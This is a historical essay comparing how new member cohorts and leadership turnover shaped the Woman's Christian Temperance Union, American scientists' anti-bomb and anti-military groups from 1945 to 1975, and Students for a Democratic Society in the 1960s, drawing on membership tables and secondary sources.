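
| Year | President | Members | Change over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1881 | Willard | 22,800 | |
| 1891 | Willard | 138,377 | Sixfold |
| 1901 | Stevens | 158,477 | +15% |
| 1911 | Stevens | 245,299 | +55% |
| 1921 | Gordon | 344,892 | +41% |
| 1931 | Boole | 372,355 | +8% |
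| 1941 | Ida Wise | 216,843 | −42% |
| 1951 | Mamie Colvin | 257,540 | +19% |
| 1961 | Ruth Tooze | 250,000 | −3% |

Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *Woman's Christian Temperance Union* gives slightly different figures, from a dissertation by Norton Mezvinsky, but they show the same pattern. It also counts local branches, which fell from 7,126 in 1890 to 7,067 in 1900, then rose to 12,000 by 1910. Growth had therefore nearly stopped in Willard's last decade, when the programme was broadest. The prospect of winning probably attracted more women than the broad programme had.

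The union's membership collapsed in the 1930s, falling by about 155,000 between 1931 and 1941. Prohibition was repealed in those years, and the Great Depression left many families with little money for dues. Membership partly recovered in the 1940s, growing slightly faster than the American population, but by 1989 the union had about 50,000 members worldwide.

### The goal survives repeal

Outsiders had begun to see the union as old before Prohibition was repealed in 1933. The Harvard Crimson's *Salvaging Souls* (1924), a student editorial, mocked a convention in Chicago where delegates pledged to protect fashionable young women and men from each other. With Prohibition in place, the union had turned to smoking, war and modern manners, and the editorial called this "the weary cry of the older generation against the younger". Harvard students were not neutral judges, since the union was campaigning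 against their own habits. But if many young people shared their view, the union already had a recruitment problem in 1924.

By the summer of 1933, sixteen states had voted to end Prohibition. Time described the women at the union's annual convention as undaunted, and they pledged to watch the polls for crooked counting by their opponents. Boole had run for the US Senate in 1920. In 1933, in her mid-seventies, she stood as a "Dry" candidate for New York's convention on repeal, according to The Political Graveyard, a database of American politicians. She gave up the national presidency that year but led the union's world organisation until 1947, when she was 88.

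Sociologists who followed Max Weber and Robert Michels expected an organisation that had lost its main fight to soften its aims in order to survive, since its officials depend on it. *Social Movements*, a two-part encyclopedia entry by Heberle and Gusfield, likewise describes how paid staff often become less militant because they don't want to put the organisation at risk. The union could have dropped the demand for a ban and taught moderate drinking, or treated alcoholism as an illness. Instead, it continued to ask for total abstinence.

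Gusfield offered two explanations. His 1955 study looked at social class. He traced the local leadership from 1885 to 1950, judging the women's standing by their husbands' occupations, and found that leaders increasingly came from lower on the social scale. In Willard's time, the union had represented leading families who wanted to help the poor by curing them of drink. After repeal it no longer spoke for the dominant classes, and its writers directed their indignation at the upper middle class, which had taken up drinking. The union kept its name and goal, but one of its main reasons for opposing drink had shifted from concern for people below its members socially to indignation at people above them.

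Turnover must account for most of this class shift. A branch president aged 30 in 1885 would have been 95 in 1950, so nearly all the local leaders were new by then. Husbands' jobs are a rough measure, since they are little guide to the class of unmarried women and may mislead about widows, and local officers may not have resembled ordinary members. Still, the shift shows that local office was reached by new people, who came from a different part of society and supported the old goal.

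Two years later, in *The Problem of Generations in an Organizational Structure*, he offered a second explanation by applying Mannheim's ideas to the union. Women formed by the struggle for Prohibition still led the union after repeal. They saw drinking as an evil that the nation had once agreed to abolish and could abolish again. Younger members, who had grown up in a country where respectable people drank, were more willing to adjust to it but had little say over policy. By holding on to office, the older women blocked the adaptation that theories of organisations had predicted.

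The list of national presidents fits this account only with a qualification, because no single veteran held on to the office. Four women held it between 1933 and 1974, for about ten years each, compared with Willard's 19. But the office could have changed hands repeatedly without passing to a new generation if each president had lived through the campaign, since someone who was 25 when Prohibition began was still only 58 in 1953.

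### Ageing leaders or a changed country?

Another explanation is that the country changed, and the union would have shrunk whoever led it. In 1890 a woman who refused wine was showing the self-control that people expected of a respectable household, but by 1950 she risked seeming odd to her neighbours. Ambitious and well-connected young women had less reason to join, so few were available to replace the old leaders. On this view, the leaders' age was a result of the union's decline.

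Public opinion supports this explanation less than might be expected. JSTOR Daily's *The Forgotten Temperance Movement of the 1950s*, which draws on the historian Pamela Pennock, reports that a third of Americans favoured restoring national prohibition in Gallup polls from the 1930s to the mid-1950s. The United States had nearly 100 million adults in 1950, so this was more than 30 million people. Even if only half of them were women, the union had enrolled fewer than one in sixty of the women who shared its goal. It had always enrolled only a small fraction of its sympathisers, but it was not short of women who agreed with it.

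The polls also raise a problem for Gusfield's second explanation. If a third of the country still wanted prohibition, the union's leaders could reasonably keep asking for it without being trapped in the past. Pennock found that many churchgoers in the 1950s thought drunkenness was a serious and growing problem that only abstinence could solve. A leader of any age who agreed with them would have seen a campaign for moderate drinking as surrender.

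Aaron and Musto (1981) make a broader objection to Gusfield's approach. *Symbolic Crusade* (Gusfield, 1986), first published in 1963, presents temperance as a contest for prestige between social groups, in which abstainers defended their declining status by trying to have their way of life honoured in law. Aaron and Musto respect the book, but think its focus on symbols distracted scholars from what campaigners said they wanted and what they did to get it. They describe the movement as a long, well-organised effort with practical aims. Alcohol did ruin families, and a woman married to a violent drunk had reason to want the saloon closed even if she wasn't anxious about her status.

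Their objection affects what counts as a failure to adapt. If temperance was mainly about prestige, continuing to support a lost ban made sense only as a protest, and younger leaders might have found a better way to win respect. If it was about reducing harm, the union should have changed its policy only if another policy would have reduced it more. Gusfield's figures show that the leaders kept the goal while the union's social position fell, but not whether they were wrong to keep it.

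The two explanations can also reinforce each other. As abstinence lost prestige, prominent women left or stopped joining, and the offices went to those who cared most about the original goal. Those officers then ran a campaign that appealed even less to the women who had stayed away. This combination of selective attrition and selective recruitment would produce an ageing, committed leadership even if nobody deliberately kept younger women out.

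### Why office can matter more than recruitment

New members can be slow to affect policy when office depends on long service. Suppose a union loses and replaces 5% of its members each year, regardless of how long they have belonged. Women who joined after some turning point, such as repeal, will be a majority after 14 years. But if national office in practice goes only to women with 25 years' membership, none of these newcomers can hold it until year 25, when they will make up 72% of the union and will have been a majority for eleven years.

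Elections don't necessarily solve this, because delegates at the union's conventions could only choose a president from among women with enough experience and support to stand. Newcomers who disliked the programme could leave much more easily than they could take over the national leadership, and each one who left made the remaining members look more content with their officers. A new president who already shares her predecessor's views might not change anything either, as with the recent handover at Coefficient Giving.

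Heberle and Gusfield observe that a movement's nature may change as a new generation grows into it. The union's history suggests that growing into a movement has to include holding its offices. Willard took office at 40, five years after the union began, when there were no veterans of an earlier victory for her to displace. Boole reached the same office at about 67, after a victory that she and her colleagues wanted to defend.

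Comparing local branches would test Gusfield's claim that older officers blocked change better than national figures can. Branches were largely autonomous, so one with younger officers could have softened its programme while national policy stayed the same. If branches with younger officers did this more often than others in similar towns, that would support Gusfield's claim. If young and old officers ran much the same campaigns, the women who might have wanted a different programme had probably never joined.

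## Scientists against the bomb: from the atomic scientists to Science for the People, 1945 to 1975

In the autumn of 1945, some of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project, the American government's secret wartime programme, began a campaign to bring the bomb under control. Over the next thirty years scientists kept campaigning against military uses of science, but they changed what they asked for, whom they tried to persuade and how they saw their own role. Scientists who disagreed with an existing group usually started another one, whereas newcomers to the Temperance Union had to win office to change its policy. Because the scientists formed separate groups, it is easier to see what each entry cohort wanted.

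### The campaign of 1945

The first campaigners were mostly junior scientists. Of the 23 delegates at their Washington office that November, only six were 35 or older and most were between 29 and 32, according to Drueding's *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (2004), which takes the figures from Smith's *A peril and a hope* (1965), the standard history of the movement. Their youth is unsurprising, since the Manhattan Project had employed mainly young men. But the senior scientists who ran the laboratories and advised the government, such as J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, stayed out, and the junior scientists had a grievance against them. In June 1945 scientists in Chicago had warned the government that using the bomb would set off an arms race. The government used it anyway, and the laboratory leaders did not publicly object.

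In October the War Department put a bill before Congress to govern atomic research in peacetime. The bill would have created a commission with sweeping powers over materials, patents and information, and military officers could have run it. Anyone who broke its security rules would have risked ten years in prison. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence endorsed the bill in a telegram, which offended many junior scientists.

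The junior scientists were of similar age, but how strongly they objected depended on where they had worked during the war. At Chicago and Oak Ridge, strict rules had stopped them from discussing their work with colleagues, and they were deeply suspicious of military control. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer had insisted on open discussion inside the laboratory, and scientists there were more willing to believe him when he said he was working to improve the bill.

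By the end of October, scientists from every major project laboratory had gathered in Washington to form the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. The War Department's bill was effectively dead by December. In August 1946 the McMahon Act put atomic energy under a civilian commission, which was the movement's clearest victory.

The scientists most wanted international control of atomic energy, and they did not get it. In Smith's account, they told the public that no country could keep a monopoly on the bomb, that there was no effective defence against it, and that an arms race would probably destroy civilisation. If they were right, only international control could make anyone safe. The United States proposed a plan for such control at the United Nations, but the Soviet Union objected to international ownership of atomic plants, and the talks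 ended in deadlock.

These scientists had an ambitious idea of their duty. Smith, quoted in Briggle's encyclopedia entry *Federation of American Scientists*, writes that they not only created a technology that changed politics but also "tried to direct that change toward a particular end". The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which Albert Einstein chaired, spoke of an "inescapable responsibility" to explain atomic energy to the public, according to Mian, Prager and von Hippel's *Once More Into the Breach* (2021). In November 1946 the committee opened a campaign to raise $1 million for this purpose, the Princeton Alumni Weekly reported.

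Arthur Compton, one of the laboratory leaders, thought scientists who spoke about politics should make clear that they spoke as citizens. The campaigners did not separate the two roles, because they believed that knowing how the bomb worked helped them see what policy it required. Smith saw a danger in this, since the public might lose respect for science if scientists drew opposite political conclusions from the same facts.

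### How the Federation shrank

Briggle estimates that about 3,000 scientists took part in the movement. The Federation had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to its own *Our History*. The *F.A.S. Newsletter* of October 1949 announced the first large membership drive. Some chapters had stopped operating, and the newsletter invited their members to join individually for $5 a year.

Membership figures for the 1950s are hard to find, but Briggle reports about thirty chapters in that decade and two by 1970. In 1969 the Federation had a budget of about $7,000 and relied mostly on volunteers. Its membership then rose by 450% between 1970 and 1974, to 5.5 times its earlier size. Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent* (1974) puts membership at about 6,000 in 1973. If it was between 6,000 and 7,000 in 1974, the Federation had about 1,100 to 1,300 members in 1970, roughly half as many as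 in 1948.

Winning civilian control had probably removed one reason to belong to the Federation. In September 1949, Americans learned that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, which cast doubt on the Federation's main remaining aim, international control. The October newsletter asked what the American plan for international control could still offer, since the plan's chief attraction had been that the United States would give up a monopoly it no longer had. It also asked whether members should now recommend concessions to the Soviet Union, and whether Congress would accept any.

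Meanwhile, political activity had become dangerous. From 1947, scientists with left-wing connections had increasing trouble getting the security clearances they needed for their work. Edward Condon, a physicist who headed the National Bureau of Standards, was suspected for years of associating with spies, but no investigation found him guilty. The Navy had one of its scientists join a local chapter of the Federation to report on it, according to the Federation's *The Early FAS and the FBI*.

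The campaigners also policed their own politics. In 1946 the movement's public education committee fired its head, Daniel Melcher, and Drueding cites FBI documents as evidence that it wanted to purge any communist influence. Later memos told members to separate political opinions from scientific facts, much as Compton had wanted. By November 1953 Senator Joseph McCarthy was investigating an army laboratory at Fort Monmouth. The Federation had begun by trying to prevent an arms race, but *Sharp Warning on Monmouth by FAS Council* (1953) shows it defending scientists on military grounds, objecting that such inquiries threatened "the scientific research which supports our national defense".

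New members can't explain much of this retreat. The Federation was short of recruits, and the doubts of 1949 came only four years after its founding. The Cold War and the investigations changed what existing members thought they could achieve and what they dared to say. Scientists with left-wing pasts had the most to lose by staying, so their departure may have added to the retreat, but the membership figures do not show who left.

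### Refusing to work, then informing the public

In *Disrupting Science*, Moore (2007) follows three groups that scientists founded after this retreat, each with a different view of a scientist's duty. The engineer Victor Paschkis organised the earliest, the Society for Social Responsibility in Science, in 1949 with encouragement from the pacifist leader A. J. Muste. Its members, some of them Quakers, refused to do work they considered destructive and urged other scientists to consider doing the same. They thought scientists had the same moral duties as anyone else, and that change would come through individual consciences rather than laws. The society remained mainly a place to discuss these choices and support people who made them, and bolder groups later overshadowed it.

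By the late 1950s the investigations had eased and the most urgent atomic issue was fallout, the radioactive material that bomb tests scattered through the atmosphere. The Federation also took up fallout, and a 1957 issue of its newsletter led with *Radiation Hazards Accumulate*. The movement's aim was therefore changing within the old organisation as well as through new ones.

In 1958 scientists at Washington University joined members of religious, women's and labour groups in founding the Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information. Many of the founders came from the campaign to ban the bomb, but the scientists persuaded the others that the committee should take no position on testing. It would explain what was known about fallout and health and leave citizens to decide what to do.

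According to Moore, the founders had several reasons for this restraint. They had already tried to get scientists to take political stands together, but few could agree on one and others feared looking disloyal. Scientists also disagreed about how harmful fallout was. The founders also believed that democracy required ordinary people to have facts from a disinterested source. The committee's idea of its duty therefore came partly from fear and partly from principle, and it is hard to tell how much from each. Like the campaigners of 1945, its members wanted to educate the public, but they no longer claimed to know from their expertise which policy to choose.

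### The profession becomes the target

Scientists who trained in the 1960s entered a profession that government money had transformed. Federal spending on scientific research and education rose from $50 million in 1939 to nearly $15 billion in 1970, and the Department of Defense provided most of the federal money for science between 1947 and 1960. The founders of the Federation had seen this arrangement develop and tried to limit it. Younger scientists took it for granted until the Vietnam War led many of them to question it.

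Charles Schwartz, a physicist at Berkeley, first tried to work through the American Physical Society (APS). In 1967 he proposed an amendment to its constitution that would have let it take a stand on the Vietnam War. According to the society's account of the dispute, members voted the amendment down because they did not think APS should take public positions on social issues.

When the society met in New York in early 1969, there were buttons and petitions against a planned anti-ballistic missile system. Schwartz and three other physicists, Martin Perl, Marc Ross and Michael Goldhaber, launched Scientists for Social and Political Action at the meeting. AIP's *Activist Groups Seek Ways To Bring Science into Politics*, a magazine report from that April, says some physicists had decided that the Federation and the existing public information groups "were not enough". About 300 people came to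 a caucus, more than 100 of them paid $5 to join there, and 20 chapters were operating by 1 March.

The group had no officers, and anyone could join. After protests at a large science convention in Boston that December, its members there began calling themselves Science for the People, and the name spread. Fox's *History of SESPA* (1970), a member's account, reports local groups in 10 cities and about 5,000 copies of one issue of the magazine. The group had 20 chapters the year before, but Fox wrote that the local groups differed greatly in size and activity, so neither the number of cities nor the number of chapters is a good measure of membership.

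Science for the People rejected both approaches that scientists had developed in the 1950s. Its members thought that informing the public did not change who held power, and that a general sense of responsibility did too little for people whom science had harmed. They disrupted professional meetings, turned down awards and demanded that speakers discuss the political consequences of their research. In New York, they tried to persuade a research institute's technical staff to leave. They also wanted science to serve poor people, Black Americans and women, and some of them later helped farmers in Central America design new ways to grow crops.

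| Group | Main aim | Whom it tried to change | A scientist's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists, 1945 | Civilian and international control of atomic energy | Government and the public | Use expert knowledge to guide policy |
| Society for Social Responsibility in Science, 1949 | An end to scientists' part in making weapons | Individual scientists | Refuse destructive work |
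| Committee for Nuclear Information, 1958 | Public understanding of fallout | Citizens | Supply facts without taking sides |
| Science for the People, 1969 | An end to science's service to the military and the powerful | The profession and society | Put scientific skills at the disposal of ordinary people |

The changes were less neat than the order of these groups can suggest. The pacifists had targeted other scientists twenty years before Science for the People did. In 1969, the same year that produced the radical Science for the People, professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded the more moderate Union of Concerned Scientists, which went back to providing information and arguing for particular policies.

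### Government advisers join the critics

The old Federation also revived, largely thanks to people who had spent years in government. In 1967 senior science advisers lost an argument within the executive branch about missile defence. Many were also frustrated by the war and had lost influence, so they began to take their case to Congress through the Federation. Herbert York, who had directed research at the Department of Defense, became its chairman. By 1972 his successor was Marvin Goldberger, who had headed Jason, an elite group of defence consultants.

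People like these had stayed out of the Federation in 1945, when junior scientists formed it partly because they did not trust their leaders to speak for them. Now the Federation's strength was its former insiders, who could contradict officials from experience. Its witnesses helped persuade the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee to refuse an expansion of missile defence in 1971.

In 1970 Jeremy Stone became the Federation's first full-time director since the 1940s, and its membership tripled in two years. Primack and von Hippel attribute the growth to both his energy and the famous advisers. Science for the People's protests attracted more attention, but the Federation's 6,000 members show that many scientists still preferred to influence policy through hearings and expert testimony.

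Other scientists pushed professional bodies to investigate. In 1966 the zoologist E. W. Pfeiffer asked the American Association for the Advancement of Science to study the herbicides the US military was spraying in Vietnam. Its leaders resisted for more than three years, during which the Army carried out most of the spraying. The commission it finally sent did careful work and photographed the damage, which helped bring the programme to an end. Scientists could thus oppose a military programme effectively while keeping to their profession's ordinary standards, though here they succeeded very late.

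### Vietnam or a new generation?

By 1969 the scientific profession consisted mostly of people who had played no part in the campaign of 1945. The American Physical Society had about 25,000 members. Even if all 3,000 participants in the original movement had been physicists who still belonged, they would have made up only 12% of the society. The members still rejected Schwartz's amendment, which suggests that new people were not enough to change the profession's idea of its duty. In 1969 they also voted to keep the society's next annual meeting in Chicago, although activists wanted to move it to protest police violence there.

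Many physicists seem to have shared the activists' opposition to missile defence but disagreed that a scientific society should campaign against it. Fox reports that a poll at the society's Washington meeting in 1969 went four to one against missile defence, though the people at that meeting may have been unusually political.

The founders of Science for the People were not all young either. Perl was 41 in early 1969, older than most of the delegates of 1945 had been. AIP's *Charles Schwartz*, an interview with the physicist, dates his "political transformation" to 1966 and 1967, when he was already established, so this was within-person change as the war escalated. York and the other advisers who went to Congress were also not new to the field when they changed their role.

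Moore's earlier dissertation, *Doing good while doing science* (1993), attributes the new organisations to circumstances that affected scientists of all ages. The political climate had become freer, protesters accused science of making war possible, and people on the left came under pressure to bring their politics into their work. Together with the loyalty investigations, these period effects explain much of the timing, because scientists fell silent when speaking out could end their careers and grew bolder as the danger eased.

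They explain less well why scientists who lived through the same events responded so differently. The best evidence that a new generation made a difference comes from MIT, where students founded the Science Action Coordinating Committee in 1968 and professors founded the Union of Concerned Scientists a few months later. Both groups supported a research stoppage on 4 March 1969, but Moore finds that the students' arguments and tactics undermined the moderate approach the professors preferred. Many students had learned their politics in the movement against the Vietnam War, and few were old enough to have feared a loyalty board.

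Career stage could explain the same contrast. Primack and von Hippel describe professors who had to win new government or industry contracts each year and could lose money or promotion by gaining a reputation as a "controversial figure". Students had fewer contracts to lose. If that was the main reason for their boldness, they should have become more cautious once they ran their own laboratories, whereas if their formative years mattered more, they should have stayed radical as professors. Following the MIT students through the 1980s would help to separate the two explanations, which Moore's comparison of organisations cannot do.

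Older habits sometimes outlasted the conditions that had encouraged them. Barry Commoner, a biologist who had helped to start the St. Louis committee, spoke at the same New York meeting where Science for the People began. By then scientists could oppose government policy far more safely than in the early 1950s, but Commoner still thought that a scientist's main job was to inform "the man in the street". He may have believed this regardless of how risky a bolder approach was. The new groups did not replace the old ideas of duty, and scientists increasingly disagreed in public about what their duty was. Moore argues that these disputes weakened scientists' political authority, much as Smith had feared, even while politicians and citizens came to rely more on scientific evidence.

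## Students for a Democratic Society: new members arrive through one issue, 1960 to 1969

The students who joined Students for a Democratic Society (SDS) in 1965 took over the organisation, whereas younger scientists who disagreed with the Federation of American Scientists usually founded their own groups. A small circle of friends had built SDS around a broad programme for changing American society, but most of the newcomers joined because they opposed the Vietnam War. Within a year and a half of SDS's first big march against the war, newcomers held most of its national offices, and three years after that the organisation broke apart.

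### A wide programme and an early quarrel

SDS began as the student branch of the League for Industrial Democracy, a socialist educational body with roots in 1905. By the mid-1950s the branch had a few hundred members, most of them inactive, according to ProQuest's *Students for a Democratic Society Papers, 1958-1970* (1977), a guide to the organisation's archive. The branch took the name SDS in 1960, the year Al Haber became president and recruited several of its later leaders at a civil rights conference.

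In June 1962 SDS members met at Port Huron, Michigan, to debate a manifesto drafted by Tom Hayden. Miller (1987) describes three days of argument over its ideas and wording before a large majority approved it at dawn on 16 June. The Port Huron Statement criticised racial and economic inequality and American policy in the Cold War. According to a summary by Connexions, an online archive, it also called for a programme against poverty and more say for workers in running companies. The statement's central idea was "participatory democracy", in which people take part directly in the decisions that affect them. Bailey (2006), in *SDS and the struggles of the 1960s*, thinks its attempt to get beyond single issues set SDS apart.

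The League was horrified because the students had let an observer from a Communist youth group attend, and because League leaders thought the manifesto blamed the United States for the Cold War while barely criticising the Soviet Union. According to Sale (1973) in *SDS*, a history based on interviews and the organisation's files, the League stopped paying Haber and Hayden, demanded the right to approve all documents and changed the lock on the students' office.

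The League's elders were drawing on their experience in the 1930s, when their student branch ignored their advice and merged with a Communist student group to form a new organisation. Michael Harrington, a socialist writer who argued the League's case, told the students that the left had settled this issue "ten or twenty years ago". The students had been children then, and they saw the League's rule against dealing with Communists as a relic. The two sides reconciled by the end of July. Haber left the New York office, the League paid for a new national secretary, and the manifesto remained unchanged. The founders of SDS had rejected a lesson their elders learned from experience, and three years later newcomers to SDS treated the founders in much the same way.

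### The newcomers of 1965

Over the next two years SDS put much of its effort into organising poor people in northern cities. In December 1964 its council approved a march on Washington against the Vietnam War, but only after a heated debate, because many members did not want SDS to become a one-issue organisation. The United States then escalated the war, and between 15,000 and 25,000 people came to the march on 17 April 1965. It was the largest peace march the country had seen.

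In June about 450 people attended the organisation's convention at Kewadin, Michigan, and perhaps 200 were newcomers. They knew SDS as the group that had called the march, much as a student today may know an AI safety group without having heard of effective altruism. The journalist Jack Newfield questioned 25 of these newer members that year. None had read Max Weber or John Stuart Mill, and fewer than five had read Lenin or Trotsky, though nearly all had read the sociologist C. Wright Mills. The sample was tiny, and nobody seems to have asked the founders the same questions.

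The new members knew less of the left's history but were no less committed. Jeff Shero, a Texan whom the convention elected vice president, told Sale that SDS was just another political organisation to a New York student, but that joining in Texas could mean you couldn't go home for Christmas.

The delegates threw out more than twenty drafts of a new Port Huron Statement, came close to abolishing the presidency and failed to find a national secretary. They also dropped the rule that barred defenders of totalitarianism from membership. Newcomers tended to think the rule irrelevant, while older members wanted to be rid of the League's Cold War politics. The vote was overwhelming, and the result alone did not show that the two groups had different reasons for it.

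SDS and the League parted on 4 October 1965. Officially, the League wanted to keep its tax exemption, which limited political activity, and SDS wanted to be free to act. By then the League was giving SDS about $3,500 a year, while SDS was spending around $60,000. An SDS mailing that May had described the League as "our parent organization", apparently because most members did not know what the League was.

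The founders returned to run the national office for one more year, with Paul Booth as national secretary. But at the convention in Clear Lake, Iowa, in the late summer of 1966, their candidate for president, Lee Webb, lost to Nick Egleson, a compromise choice. The other two top posts went to Carl Davidson and Greg Calvert, who belonged to "Prairie Power", the newer activists from the Midwest and Southwest. Calvert was 28, older than Hayden, so the old and new leaders differed more in when they had joined than in age.

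The prairie label fits these leaders better than it fits the members. A membership survey in March 1966 found that half the members lived in seven populous states, including New York, California and Massachusetts. Sale describes the newcomers as mostly non-Jewish and from non-professional families. But Dick Flacks, a sociologist and early SDS member, studied students who had joined a sit-in at the University of Chicago that May and found that most had professional fathers and nearly half were Jewish by birth. These protesters were also part of the new wave, though they may have been unusual because Chicago was an elite university.

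### How far the numbers can be trusted

| Date | All members, estimated | Registered nationally | Chapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1960 | 250 | Unknown | 8 |
| May 1962 | 800 | Unknown | 10 |
| October 1963 | 1,500 | 610 | 19 |
| December 1964 | 2,500 | 1,365 | 41 |
| June 1965 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 80 |
| October 1965 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 89 |
| June 1966 | 15,000 | 6,000 | 172 |
| June 1967 | 30,000 | 6,371 | 247 |
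| June 1968 | 40,000–100,000 | Unknown | 350 |
| November 1968 | 80,000–100,000 | Unknown | 350–400 |
| June 1969 | 30,000–100,000 | Unknown | About 300 |

These figures come from Sale, and ProQuest reprints most of them. The national registrations are the most reliable, because people had to send in a card and pay dues, but even they are approximate, and Sale elsewhere gives 5,500 for June 1966. The chapter counts also vary. For the academic year 1964–65, ProQuest's account gives 27, while the table it reprints gives 41 and then 80.

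Estimates of total membership are much less reliable. In 1965 chapters kept poor records of their local members, and the national office kept none. SDS spokesmen claimed 10,000 members that October. Sale puts question marks beside the totals from June 1968 onwards, and the range for June 1969 is too wide to show whether SDS grew or shrank in the year before it split.

The registrations are still good enough to show how fast newcomers became a majority. They rose from 1,365 in December 1964 to about 4,000 in October 1965, so even if nobody had left, the earlier members would have made up only about a third of the total. The change took less than a year, compared with 14 years at the 5% annual turnover in the earlier Temperance Union example. Newcomers could also reach office quickly. Carl Oglesby had been a member for about six months when he became president at the Kewadin convention.

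The number of members registered with the national office hardly grew after mid-1966, while estimated total membership doubled. If that estimate is roughly right, about four in five members in 1967 belonged only to a local chapter, and the national office had no list of their names.

### Growth without teaching

In the summer of 1965, according to Sale, the national office was receiving letters at a rate at least a hundred times higher than ever before. The office had no elected national secretary, and most of its staff were inexperienced. To share the dull jobs equally, they agreed that whoever mailed the last copy of a pamphlet had to print and staple the next batch. As a result, nobody mailed the last copy. The shelves filled with single pamphlets, and by the end of June the office was sending out almost no literature.

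That autumn, students started or revived at least 44 chapters, more than a third of the 124 that existed by December. A new chapter might have no members who had met SDS's founders.

Fast growth doesn't fully explain the problem. SDS more than tripled in size between December 1960 and May 1962, and the newcomers of those years wrote the Port Huron Statement with the people who had recruited them. But SDS had just 800 members, so a few energetic people could still know most of the active ones. The early recruits were also helping to form the organisation's ideas, which is easier than learning someone else's.

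New members also had plenty to read. SDS sent out 20,000 copies of the Port Huron Statement in its first two years and printed another 20,000 in late 1964. Those 40,000 copies were more than twice the estimated membership of June 1966, though many went to people who never joined. But new members had far less chance to argue about the ideas with anyone who had helped work them out.

The founders saw this and tried to fix it. In December 1965 they held a "rethinking conference" for about 360 people, hoping to repeat what had happened at Port Huron. Todd Gitlin, a former president, reported that almost everyone he spoke to thought the conference was a disaster. It did lead to a weekly newspaper and the Radical Education Project, which was supposed to write papers for new members. By 1967 the project had left SDS after a dispute over whether it should do research or train organisers.

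The people who joined SDS because of the war did not turn it into an antiwar organisation, at least at national level. The founders feared that focusing on the war would trap SDS in a single issue, and the newcomers disliked taking direction from the centre, so neither group made SDS lead the antiwar movement. At the end of 1965, SDS was the best-known student opponent of the war but had no official position on it. That December its council voted down a call for the immediate withdrawal of American troops, and Helen Garvy, one of the older members, recalled that younger ones couldn't understand why.

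If the war itself changed everyone, and the newcomers' lack of schooling made little difference, old and new members should have reacted to events in similar ways. One such event came in February 1966, when the government announced that it would draft students with low class rankings or poor results in a special exam. The founders in the national office responded with a mock exam about Vietnam, and in May members handed out 500,000 copies at 850 test centres. Students read it, then went in and took the government's exam. Meanwhile, chapters protested against universities that were ready to give the government their students' rankings. At Chicago, about 400 students occupied the administration building.

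The contrast suggests that the cohorts differed, but other factors may have contributed to it. A national office is bound to prefer national campaigns, whoever runs it, and the Chicago chapter had experienced members nearby, including Flacks and Bob Ross, another early leader.

### The press as recruiter

In *The whole world is watching*, Gitlin argues that news coverage changed the movement it described. He concentrated on *The New York Times* and CBS, according to In These Times' *In Praise of The Whole World Is Watching*. The University of California Press's outline of the book lists the surge in membership, Prairie Power and the founders' loss of influence in one chapter, on the crisis of 1965. In a review also titled *The Whole World is Watching*, Lazere says Gitlin gives the liberal media much of the blame for the movement's later splintering.

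The events of October 1965 show how this could work. Two newspaper columnists accused SDS of having a "master plan" to sabotage the war effort by helping men avoid the draft. The "plan" was a list of suggestions in a newsletter, all of which the SDS council had already rejected. Two days later Attorney General Nicholas Katzenbach told reporters that his department was looking into Communists in the antiwar movement, and he mentioned SDS. About a thousand people then took out national memberships. A Harvard organiser who went out with 30 membership cards had to fetch more half an hour later.

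SDS had a cautious proposal on the draft, which encouraged men to apply for legal status as conscientious objectors. Its members rejected it by 279 to 243. Some of the new recruits had therefore joined because of a draft campaign that did not exist.

This is good evidence that publicity brought people in, but weaker evidence that it selected a particular kind of person. One student in Chicago said he wanted to be on the list if SDS was going to be accused of communism, and people like him probably responded to the attacks. But nobody compared that month's recruits with earlier ones. Sale's chapter *fall 1968* describes how membership also soared after sympathetic magazine articles. The war is another serious explanation for the growth. On the same October weekend as Katzenbach's remarks, up to 100,000 people demonstrated in more than 90 cities, and many students might have looked for an antiwar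 group even if no columnist had mentioned SDS.

Reporters also needed someone to quote, which was awkward for an organisation that distrusted leaders. Booth answered the accusations at a press conference in Washington, where he proposed that young men be allowed to do public service instead of fighting. He had consulted a few friends but not the members. Many chapters thought the statement far too timid, and Shero complained that reporters should have gone to the local chapters. Booth needed the newcomers' trust, and he lost some of it by acting as the spokesman the press wanted.

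Gitlin was one of the displaced founders, so he had a motive to blame the press for what went wrong. But he also blamed the founders, telling Sale that the failure of leadership in 1965 was undeniable and that they had been "just plain stupid" about the antiwar movement.

### No handover

Graduation did not force people out of SDS. In the March 1966 survey, which sampled 5% of the national membership, only 40% were undergraduates, while 25% were graduate students, 20% were not students and 10% were still at high school. But a student organisation still has to replace its members every few years. Someone who started university in 1961 would normally have graduated by 1965, so SDS might have lost its founding circle even in peacetime.

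The founders had moved away from the campuses before they lost control of the organisation. From 1963 many of them worked on the projects in poor neighbourhoods, and Gitlin told Sale that their hearts were no longer with the students. When the newcomers arrived in the summer of 1965, the national office had too few experienced people to train them. Booth wanted to step down in 1966, but nobody at the council meeting volunteered to replace him. Jane Adams, an organiser from the newer group, finally agreed to fill in temporarily.

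At Clear Lake some older members tried to set up an organisation for people who had outgrown SDS. Earlier attempts had produced only a few scattered local groups, and this one also failed. Most of the founders stayed politically active elsewhere, and the newer members lost easy access to them.

The founders had gone to the cities before the war escalated, so the war can't explain their absence. The missing handover is therefore the most convincing of these explanations. The war still mattered because it brought in thousands of people just when hardly anyone was left on campus to receive them.

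### The split

SDS became more radical over the next three years. In 1967 its chapters led increasingly confrontational protests, which, according to ProQuest, convinced some members that ordinary methods of protest did not work. Members of Progressive Labor, a small Maoist party, had also joined SDS and wanted students to ally with the working class. Their main opponents, including Bernardine Dohrn and Mark Rudd, placed their hopes in militant young people.

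SDS split into roughly three factions at its national convention in June 1969. One, the Weathermen, soon went underground, and three of its members died in March 1970 when a bomb they were making exploded in a New York house. Progressive Labor kept a version of SDS going, with perhaps two or three thousand members by that summer. The third faction collapsed within a year.

If the split came from forgetting what the League knew about disciplined parties, the newcomers weren't the only ones who forgot. Haber defended the decision to drop the rule against Communists, and many of the founders had supported it. In 1966 John Maher, whose brother belonged to Progressive Labor, suggested that members of such parties should at least have to disclose their membership. The council rejected the idea by 41 votes to 3, and most people treated the danger of a takeover as a joke.

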